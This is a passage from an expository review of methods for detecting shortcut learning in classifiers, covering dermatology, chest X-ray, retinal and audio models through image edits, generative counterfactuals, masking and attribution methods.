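Doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so the marked lesions in a clinic's archive would include more melanomas and odd-looking moles than the unmarked ones. They would get higher scores even from a classifier that ignored ink. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason a subgroup test cannot confirm a shortcut. When each mole is compared with itself, with and without ink, its shape and color and the patient's age and skin tone cannot explain a change in the score.

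The paired results also show that an ordinary test could have hidden the problem. If all the melanomas in a test set had pen marks and none of the harmless moles did, this classifier would have had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 84.1%. Because that is slightly better than its performance without any ink, a buyer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Two photographs of the same mole always differ slightly, and a classifier may respond to the difference. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured this more recently for the same product, Moleanalyzer-Pro from the German company FotoFinder, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis against variations*. They took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions, repeating shots, rotating the camera and changing the zoom. The diagnosis changed in 7.5% of repeat pictures. The researchers describe this as high robustness,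 which is fair for a tool that assists a doctor. But an auditor who re-photographed 149 moles after some trivial change could expect about 11 changed diagnoses even if the change had no effect.

The pen marks had a much larger effect than that. At least 41 of the 107 harmless moles (38%) went from cleared to flagged, whereas random variation between photographs should push some scores up and others down.

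### Adding the cue by computer

An auditor can avoid variation between photographs by editing a single image. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues pasted six designs of scale bar from different manufacturers onto pictures of 130 lesions. Scale bars are small rulers that some camera systems print on an image. Four of the designs reduced Moleanalyzer-Pro's specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%, and with the worst one it flagged every harmless mole as melanoma.

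*Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, by Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), tested the effect of the dark ring that the tube of a dermatoscope can leave around the edge of a picture. The researchers added small, medium and large rings to pictures of 233 lesions. Small and medium rings made little difference, but large ones reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms among the 173 harmless lesions from 6 to 21. Testing several sizes shows a clinic how much of the artefact it can tolerate, whereas the product would have passed a single test with a medium ring.

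AUC barely changed in this experiment (0.961 without rings, 0.962 with large ones). AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a ring adds a similar amount to every score, melanomas still rank above harmless lesions, but more harmless lesions cross the fixed threshold of 0.5 at which the product reports cancer. Auditors therefore need to report AUC and also count decisions at the product's own threshold.

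All of these tests needed only black-box access, so FotoFinder or a hospital could have run them before using a classifier on patients. The tests leave little doubt that the classifiers relied on the altered cues, but they do not show that each cue predicted the label in the training data, as a shortcut must. Winkler and colleagues suggested that pen marks were more common on melanomas in the training images, but did not demonstrate it. A scale bar might confuse the classifier simply because it had rarely seen one. A false alarm is no better for the patient either way, but the repair differs. A developer would balance the training data if the cue predicted the label, or add examples of the object if it was unfamiliar.

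The results also may not apply to later versions. The developer trained the 2019 classifier on more than 120,000 images and the one in the scale-bar study on more than 150,000.

### Generating images that change the score

Researchers had to think of pen marks, scale bars and dark rings before they could test them. A generative model, a program that produces images, can help find unsuspected cues. The method searches for changes to the picture that would alter the classifier's output.

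DeGrave, Cai and colleagues adapted a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The team included DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had audited the COVID-19 detectors.

1. The auditor takes a finished classifier and leaves it unchanged.
2. A second network, the generator, receives a photograph and a target score. The researchers divided scores into ten bands, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and aimed for the middle of the chosen band.
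3. The generator produces an altered photograph, and the classifier scores it. The further the score is from the target, the larger the penalty.
4. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from altered ones. The generator incurs a penalty when the discriminator can spot its work, which pushes it towards realistic pictures.
5. The generator then tries to turn the altered photograph back into the original. A poor reconstruction brings a third penalty, which discourages it from replacing the mole with a different one.
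6. Training repeats these steps over many images, adjusting the generator to reduce

total penalty = realism + score error + 3 × reconstruction error

The weight on reconstruction controls how much the picture may change. The original technique used a weight of 100, but the researchers lowered it to 3 so that people could see the differences.

After training the generator, the auditor uses it to make two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Comparing these two with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because any trace the generator leaves on everything it produces, such as a slight blur, will be in both.

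The researchers also corrected a flaw in the original technique. Its discriminator compared altered images with real images that had received the target score. Suppose that photographs with high scores often included clothing, but clothing did not affect the classifier's score. The generator could then have passed the discriminator's test by adding clothes, and an auditor would have wrongly reported clothing as a cue. The new discriminator compares altered images with real images of every score, so such changes no longer help the generator pass.

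### What dermatologists saw in five classifiers

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023, reports an audit of five classifiers.

| Classifier | What it was | How the auditors obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A reproduction of a well-known academic model described as "dermatologist-level" | Public weights |
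| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic model; a later version has the CE mark | Public weights |
| Scanoma | A consumer phone app | Extracted from the Android app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | A consumer phone app | Extracted from the Android app |
| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Retrained by the auditors |

Auditors need the classifier's weights for this method because they train the generator on how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the image. They could inspect the two apps only because the developers had put the whole model on the user's phone. ModelDerm's developers declined to supply the newer version, citing plans to commercialize it, and the developers of other prominent classifiers refused too. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the CE-marked version of ModelDerm.

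For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermatoscope pictures and another on ordinary photographs. Two dermatologists discarded altered images with visible defects. They then examined pairs made from 192 originals without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had classified as malignant. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, first in their own words and later using a list compiled from those descriptions.

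Much of what they saw made medical sense. The most common difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, and darker lesions usually scored higher. ModelDerm was the exception on dermatoscope pictures, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks and to the number of colors in a lesion, both of which dermatologists use.

The skin around the lesion also affected the results. More prominent skin grooves lowered the scores of Scanoma and ModelDerm, and Scanoma wrongly flagged one harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked them. Hair was usually associated with a benign result on dermatoscope pictures but sometimes with a malignant one on ordinary photographs. A pinker image made DeepDerm less likely to report cancer and Scanoma more likely. The researchers considered this effect almost certainly undesirable,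 since a pink tint can come from the lighting or the camera.

It is harder to tell whether some cues are shortcuts. Brown spots on nearby skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor. Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might associate hair with melanoma if its training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the training data.

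A classifier's agreement with dermatologists was also a poor indicator of its accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image in a pair looked malignant, yet other classifiers in the audit were more accurate. All five classifiers performed poorly on a separate collection of biopsied lesions with diverse skin tones. That collection had only 282 suitable images, too few to train a generator, so the detailed audit used other images. The dermatoscope images among them showed mostly light skin.

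### When the edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to generated images is that the auditor no longer controls the edit. The classifiers tended to give higher scores to ordinary photographs with darker skin around the lesion. This was most noticeable in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. It could mean that the classifiers were more likely to report cancer in people with dark skin, that they responded to dim lighting, or both. The generator learned from photographs in which the effects of skin tone and lighting look alike, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two with their images. Photographing the same patients under two lamps could separate them, because only the light would change.

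A generator designed to change a classifier's score may do so through faint pixel patterns that no dermatologist would notice. The dermatologists would then describe whatever visible change accompanied the pattern and wrongly attribute the new score to it. Discarding images with obvious defects doesn't prevent this.

The audit's best safeguard was a check on color that did not use the generator. The researchers shifted the color of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and scored them again. As the images became pinker, DeepDerm's scores fell and Scanoma's rose, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, enough to change the diagnosis of a borderline lesion. This is strong evidence that color affects both classifiers' scores. The researchers could not check most of the other cues this way because no reliable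 tool could, for example, add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The findings about grooves and hair therefore depend on the generator alone.

The audit could also miss cues. The researchers used only the 92 of 889 ordinary photographs that passed the quality checks for all five classifiers, so the audit would have missed any cue found only in the rest. They warn that the method reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as adhesive patches. The dermatologists could also report only what they could see and describe. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework from Google in which experts from several disciplines interpret the images, which should help with cues that come from how a clinic operates rather than from the disease.

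Other researchers start with a suspected cue and try to change only that. Weng and colleagues use a generative model to add or remove one feature within a limited region, then measure how much the prediction changes. This tests the suspected cue more cleanly than an open search does, but it won't find unexpected ones. It works well to run the open search first, then use the narrower edit to test the cues it finds.

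The main reason for such edits, given in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), is that a hospital may have no test data without the link between cue and disease. Editing the cue breaks that link artificially. However, the method assumes that the researchers have recorded every relevant common cause, which they admit is probably untrue of real data. For example, very sick patients might tend to have both chest drains and heart-monitor wires, while the dataset records only the drains. A generator that learned from these data to "add a drain" might add wires too, and the auditor would attribute the wires' effect to the drain.

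The same researchers compare an edit that holds the X-ray view fixed with one that also lets the view change in response, as it might in a real hospital. An auditor needs the first to measure reliance on a single cue. The second better predicts how scores would differ between realistic patients, but it mixes the effects of several cues.

### Removing the part that should matter

An auditor can also hide the organ or lesion that contains the disease. If the classifier still performs well, it must be getting information from somewhere else. For this test, the auditor only needs to know where a doctor would look and doesn't need a list of suspected cues.

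Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina in *Mask of truth* (2024; journal version May 2025). They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained separate models on five versions of the images: complete, with the lungs removed along their outline, with a rectangle around the lungs removed, with only the lungs visible, and with only the rectangle visible. The models had to recognize five findings, including pneumonia, collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs.

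Even with the whole rectangle removed, models trained on such images had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding. They may have partly relied on guessing the patient's age or sex from the rest of the picture, but a simple model given only the birth year, sex and X-ray view did worse, with AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the test used only 75 images and the resident also found complete images difficult without knowing the view.

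If a model trained on X-rays without lungs can predict the label, the remaining pixels carry information about it, but a model trained on complete X-rays may not rely on them. Sourget and colleagues point out that two earlier studies, one of melanoma pictures with the lesion removed and one of retinal photographs, had trained and tested only on the same kind of masked image. They also trained models on complete X-rays and tested them on masked ones. For all five findings, these models did better without the lungs than with only the lungs visible.

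That is much closer to evidence of reliance, but the masks cause problems. Removing the lungs along their outline leaves their shape, the heart and perhaps some of the fluid visible. Showing only the lungs removes the heart, which a model legitimately needs to detect an enlarged heart. Both versions also look unlike anything the model saw in training, and the lungs-only version differs more from a complete X-ray. The models did much better when the researchers showed the surrounding rectangle instead of the lungs alone, so some of the useful information lay just outside the lungs, in an area that contains both real anatomy and possible shortcuts.

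When the researchers tested their models on complete X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the models trained on images without lungs mostly dropped close to chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. This is consistent with their having learned peculiarities of the Spanish collection. But these models had not been trained on complete X-rays, so the change in format may explain part of the drop.

The retinal photographs show how a classifier can pass a masking test and still have a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the hollow in its center. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of disease. The researchers used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs. As one would hope, models that saw only the disc did better, with an AUC of 0.78, than models trained and tested without it, which had an AUC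 of 0.58, or 0.44 with a rectangle removed.

The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in one diagnostic group but not the other. With the smallest enlargement, the disc-only model's AUC reached 1.0. The model was evidently sensitive to the size of the area, so it may have been relying on the disc's size rather than on signs of disease. A heat map that highlighted the disc would not show which of these the model used. A model that relies on disc size could do worse for groups with few images in the training data, because disc size varies between populations.

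### Editing the model's internal numbers

Some cues affect the whole image, so an auditor can't cut them out or paste them in. A brain scanner, for example, can change the contrast and noise of an entire scan. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, instead edited the numbers that a classifier computes just before its answer. They studied a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease, using brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. A generative model estimated what the classifier's internal numbers would have been without the influence of the site, and the classifier then computed its answer from those estimates.

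Removing site information from the scans reduced the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65. Site information therefore accounted for more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is evidence that the model relied on this information and didn't just encode it. The test requires the weights and a record of where each scan came from, but no external hospital. It also assumes that the generative model removes only site information. If some sites had patients with more advanced disease, the edit might also have erased real signs of Parkinson's, which would make the shortcut look larger than it was.

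Removing the patient's sex changed the AUC by only 0.004, and Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the model did not use sex as a shortcut. The result supports only the narrower claim that sex contributed almost nothing to the model's overall performance on these people. As with the dark rings, a cue can move many scores across a threshold without changing the AUC. To find out whether sex affected individual diagnoses, an auditor would have to count how many diagnoses changed when the researchers removed sex from the images.

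## Planted shortcuts as a test of attribution methods

The dermatology audit searched for unsuspected cues with generated images, which requires a specially trained network for each classifier and many hours of experts' time. Attribution methods take less work because an auditor can apply them directly to a finished model. However, as with the COVID-19 detectors, a heat map may suggest a cue without establishing how much the model relies on it. To test how far auditors can trust these maps, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attributions reveal it.

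### How the main methods work

Write f(x) for the score a model gives to input x, and xⱼ for one of the input's p features, such as the brightness of a pixel. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes:

gradientⱼ = ∂f(x) / ∂xⱼ

The gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. It also tends to be noisy for images, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

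Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, often an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is its effect on the score when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

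Shapleyⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest come from the baseline. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs such as SHAP estimate the sum from a sample of the sets. Some lenders use SHAP's output to explain credit decisions. Shapley values need only black-box access, whereas the other two methods normally need the weights.

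Suppose an invented model scores X-rays for collapsed lung from two inputs, whether a chest drain is visible (1 or 0) and the width of the air gap around the lung in centimetres:

score = 0.05 + 0.6 × drain + 0.1 × gap

A patient with a drain and a 2 cm gap scores 0.85. An untreated patient with the same gap scores 0.25.

| Method | Treated patient: drain | Treated patient: gap | Untreated patient: drain | Untreated patient: gap |
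|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline with no drain and no gap | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley, baseline of all patients (9.8% with drains, average gap 0.2 cm) | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.18 |

For the treated patient, every method correctly shows that the drain matters most. For the untreated patient, the second row gives the drain an attribution of zero, although adding a drain would raise the score by 0.6. An auditor who saw only that row would conclude that the model based its score on the lung.

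When inputs interact, a cue's attribution can also differ from the model's reliance on it even when the image contains the cue. Suppose the score is 0.05 + 0.4 × drain × gap. The treated patient still scores 0.85, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 0.4 of the 0.8 above the baseline to each input. But erasing the drain would lower the score by the full 0.8.

### The tag on the horse pictures

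Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed early on that heat maps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the model from the output score. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel values add up to the output score.

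Both classifiers recognised horses accurately. The heat maps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Those for the other, an older kind of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's horse score but barely affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from car to horse.

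People can't inspect thousands of heat maps one by one, so the researchers automated part of the work with a method they called Spectral Relevance Analysis. It shrinks the heat maps for a class to a common size and groups similar ones into clusters, and a person then looks at examples from each cluster. The horse maps fell into four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide pictures. The method also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when inspecting heat maps by hand. The neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that makes pictures square, which was mostly plain blue on aeroplane pictures.

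Both shortcuts were well suited to this method because they were visible and appeared in a consistent place. The study also couldn't measure how many shortcuts the method missed, since nobody knew how many the two classifiers had.

### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed that uncertainty by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used hand X-rays labeled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labeled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes to the training images of one class, or slightly blurred the background.

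They then used a paired perturbation test to check whether each model relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many it reclassified into the class that had carried the cue in training. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it reclassified more than 85% of the images, and as clean if it reclassified fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

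The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions produced heat maps. TCAV, a concept activation method, measured how sensitive a class score was to a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", that the user defined with example images. Training-point ranking listed the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three need the model's weights, and the ranking also needs the training data.

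The researchers measured how visually similar each heat map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue. Two unrelated images score close to 0 on this measure, and values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The table gives the results for images containing the tag.

| Attribution method | Bone age: model relying on tag | Bone age: clean model | Dogs: model relying on tag | Dogs: clean model |
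|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a model relied on it. On the dog photographs, the clean model's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the model that relied on it. An auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would have learned very little about the model. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, came closest to the ideal map but also gave the strongest false alarms. Earlier studies had found that methods of this type barely respond to changes in a network's later layers, which may explain both results.

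Concept activation did better on false alarms, because it did not flag clean models. It also detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them. Training-point ranking worked for all three cues if the auditor started from an image that contained the cue, because the most influential training images then tended to contain it as well. Heat maps did not reliably reveal the blur, and neither did concept activation, even when the researchers tested for blur specifically.

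An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it. In that situation, concept activation scores for the wrist and other bones did not differ detectably between clean models and those relying on a shortcut, so they gave no warning. For heat maps, the evidence is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. The two models' maps did differ on bone-age images without the tag, with a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. However, an auditor usually has no clean model for comparison, and a difference between maps does not identify the missing tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from clean and shortcut-reliant models, and concludes more favourably that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

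Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
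|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Heat maps lowered its median rating only from 4 to 3, which would not stop anyone from installing the classifier. The study is weaker evidence about hospitals, because a radiologist might recognise a suspicious hospital tag more readily than these participants did.

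### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Better software might have fixed these failures, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of the problem is mathematical. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether small changes to a feature affect the score, and sees only the attribution. Whatever rule the auditor uses to turn the attribution into an answer,

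sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that doesn't, each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, a sum of 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the average baseline score. The method must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both conditions. The feature must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the auditor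 is asking about. The auditor must know nothing about the model except that it belongs to a flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size. The result doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the common methods recover the model's behaviour exactly.

An invented example shows how an attribution can fail. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the brightness of a hospital tag. The score is 0.2 with no tag, rises steadily to 0.8 at half brightness, and falls steadily back to 0.2 at full brightness. On an image with a fully bright tag, the score is the same as the baseline score with no tag, so a complete method must give the tag an attribution of zero. Yet dimming the tag by a tenth would raise the score by 0.12.

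The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these methods. If the auditor treats a chest drain as a single feature and uses the same X-ray without the drain as the baseline, completeness guarantees that the attribution equals the difference in the classifier's score between the two images. This is equivalent to a paired perturbation test, and it requires the auditor to have already thought of drains as a possible shortcut.

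A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five standard tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three standard image datasets. They changed one feature at a time to see which ones affected the score, then checked whether the attributions identified them. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including gradients, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image test treated each pixel as a feature, so it is weaker evidence of whether an auditor could spot a whole tag on a heat map.

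The researchers' alternative is to query the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the score can't change faster than the feature does, n random queries detect a response of at least ε within a range δ with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

Five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in the score within a 5% change in one feature. For ten pixels that may vary independently, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 queries. An auditor who already suspects a watermark can avoid most of these queries by erasing the whole mark at once.

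When features are correlated, as a shortcut and the real signal always are in the training data, two equally accurate models may rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can cover all the features, be faithful to each such model, and remain stable from one to another. This matters more to a buyer whose vendor retrains the product every few months than to someone auditing one fixed model, because the old ranking may not describe the new model.

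All of this assumes an honest developer, but a developer can also build a model so that its explanations mislead an outside auditor.

### Comparing heat maps across models

Newer methods are meant to overcome these failures by combining many attributions or comparing several models. Their developers tested them on research models, not commercial products.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR, a method for cues that people can't see, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. For example, a network can often recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray or brain scan, though a doctor may be unable to say which part of the image reveals it. OSCAR uses three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a model trained to predict sex.

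1. The auditor makes heat maps for all three models on the same test images.
2. A program divides each map into regions and ranks the regions from most to least important.
3. It takes each region's median rank across all images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. It removes from the audited model's ranking and the sex model's ranking whatever the reference model's ranking can predict, then correlates what remains.

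This partial correlation is high when the audited model differs from the reference model in the direction of the sex model. The reference model should also reduce the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. If heat maps highlight a region regardless of what the model relies on, the reference model's maps will highlight it too, and the calculation will discount it.

The researchers planted very strong shortcuts. For fluid around the lungs, they trained the audited model on CheXpert X-rays of 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without it, plus only 25 images each of women without fluid and men with it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. It was 0.85 to 0.97 for a model that recognised blond hair in photographs of faces, and 0.89 for one that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. As the researchers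 made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

A test of encoding would have missed this change. A simple program could predict sex from the internal numbers of one X-ray network with an AUC of 0.92 after the most skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that how well a network encodes a feature is a poor guide to how much it relies on that feature.

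A correlation between rankings doesn't prove that the model relies on sex. Two models can use the same region for different reasons, especially when fluid and breast tissue both affect the lower part of an X-ray. The researchers therefore used OSCAR's maps to weaken the suspected shortcut regions inside the audited network and strengthen the regions relevant to the task. They measured accuracy for the combination of sex and label on which the model performed worst.

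| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hair color, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| Hair color, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% |

Randomly rearranged maps gave the first network an average of only 21.1%, which is good evidence that OSCAR had found the right regions on faces. The X-ray results are much less convincing. The researchers suggest this is because the fluid appears in different places in different patients, so one map cannot fit them all.

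OSCAR requires the audited model's weights, labels for the suspected trait, and suitable data for training the other two models. The auditor must know which trait the cue might reveal, but doesn't need to know what the cue looks like. The images must also be aligned so that the same region shows the same body part in every patient.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Averaging across a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) adapts OSCAR to compare the three models on each image separately. A program then sorts the resulting maps into recurring patterns, usually eight, and the auditor inspects typical images from each.

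The researchers tested the method on images of faces, birds, chest X-rays, skin lesions and slides of lymph-node tissue. In one group of face pictures, the model misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. The researchers also used the groups' error rates to choose a fifth of the images in a new sample for inspection, and this fifth consistently contained well over a fifth of the errors. This result is modest, since an auditor with labels for both sex and disease could find the worst-performing combination directly. The groups are more useful as clues to where in the image the problem lies.

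To check those locations, the researchers covered the suspected shortcut regions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. For one X-ray network, covering regions chosen separately for each image reduced the gap from 41.4 to 29.6 percentage points. But covering random regions also reduced it by 2.1 points on average, and the effect varied widely between trained models. On the tissue slides, where the planted cue was the medical center that supplied the slide, covering the regions picked out by the groups widened one network's gap by 9.7 points. Differences in staining or scanner affect a whole slide, so there may be no region to cover.

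Adjusting regions inside the network worked better. In a second X-ray network, weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions reduced the gap from 36.9 to 24.1 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. The method requires the same access as OSCAR and examines one named trait at a time. Its maps also require careful reading, because a region can stand out when the audited model and the trait model both give it less importance than expected.

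### Naming the cue with language models

A heat map shows where a cue is, but a person still has to recognise what it is. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (September 2026) used language models for this step in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. Their method needs only black-box access to the sound classifier.

The method divides a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's score changes. It keeps the 10% of the recording that affects the score most. Six audio models describe these fragments. A text model then summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as five concepts, and the method keeps a concept only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

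The researchers planted shortcuts by choosing training recordings in which two sounds occurred together, such as applause and laughter. To confirm that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they checked whether it did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. The table gives recall averaged over the target class and all other classes.

| Target and planted cue | Recall with the cue | Recall without the cue | Relevant concept found |
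|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts, and an auditor who listened to the fragments might have recognised the fourth, the wind. It found no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut. None of the planted cues appeared in its reports on classifiers trained without them.

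This method handles unknown cues better than a heat map alone, because nobody told the language models what to listen for. But the reports on the shortcut classifiers were based on recordings that contained the planted cue, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an auditor's sample lacks it. The method also produced some false leads. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, it reported "beep" and "explosion". The researchers think that the beeps were snippets of music and that the audio models mistook dense applause for an explosion. An auditor would need to add or remove each reported sound to find out whether the classifier relies on it.

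### Searching the features inside a network

In November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied attribution to concepts inside a network instead of to pixels. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal numbers z. If s(z) is the final score, one simple measure of reliance is the rate at which the score changes along that direction:

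reliance on v = ∇s(z) · v

Other versions delete the concept's value or replace it with the value from another image, as in a paired perturbation test. During training, the researchers penalise the network for relying on the unwanted concept, which also checks whether they have found the right concept.

They tested this on pictures in which every landbird had land behind it and every waterbird had water, so the network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. With the penalties on the network's last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%.

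In that experiment, the researchers already knew that the background was the problem. For CheXpert X-rays, they automated the search for suspicious concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the classifier's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active on any one image. When they penalised the classifier for relying on the concepts found this way, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose to its ceiling, even though they had linked a shortcut to the label. Finding the features requires access to the model's weights, and checking them this way requires retraining, so the method suits a developer better than a hospital that has bought a finished product.

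## Searching the training data and the training process for shortcuts

A developer can start looking for shortcuts before having a model to inspect. A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a model can read it from the input. Anyone with the training data can measure both.

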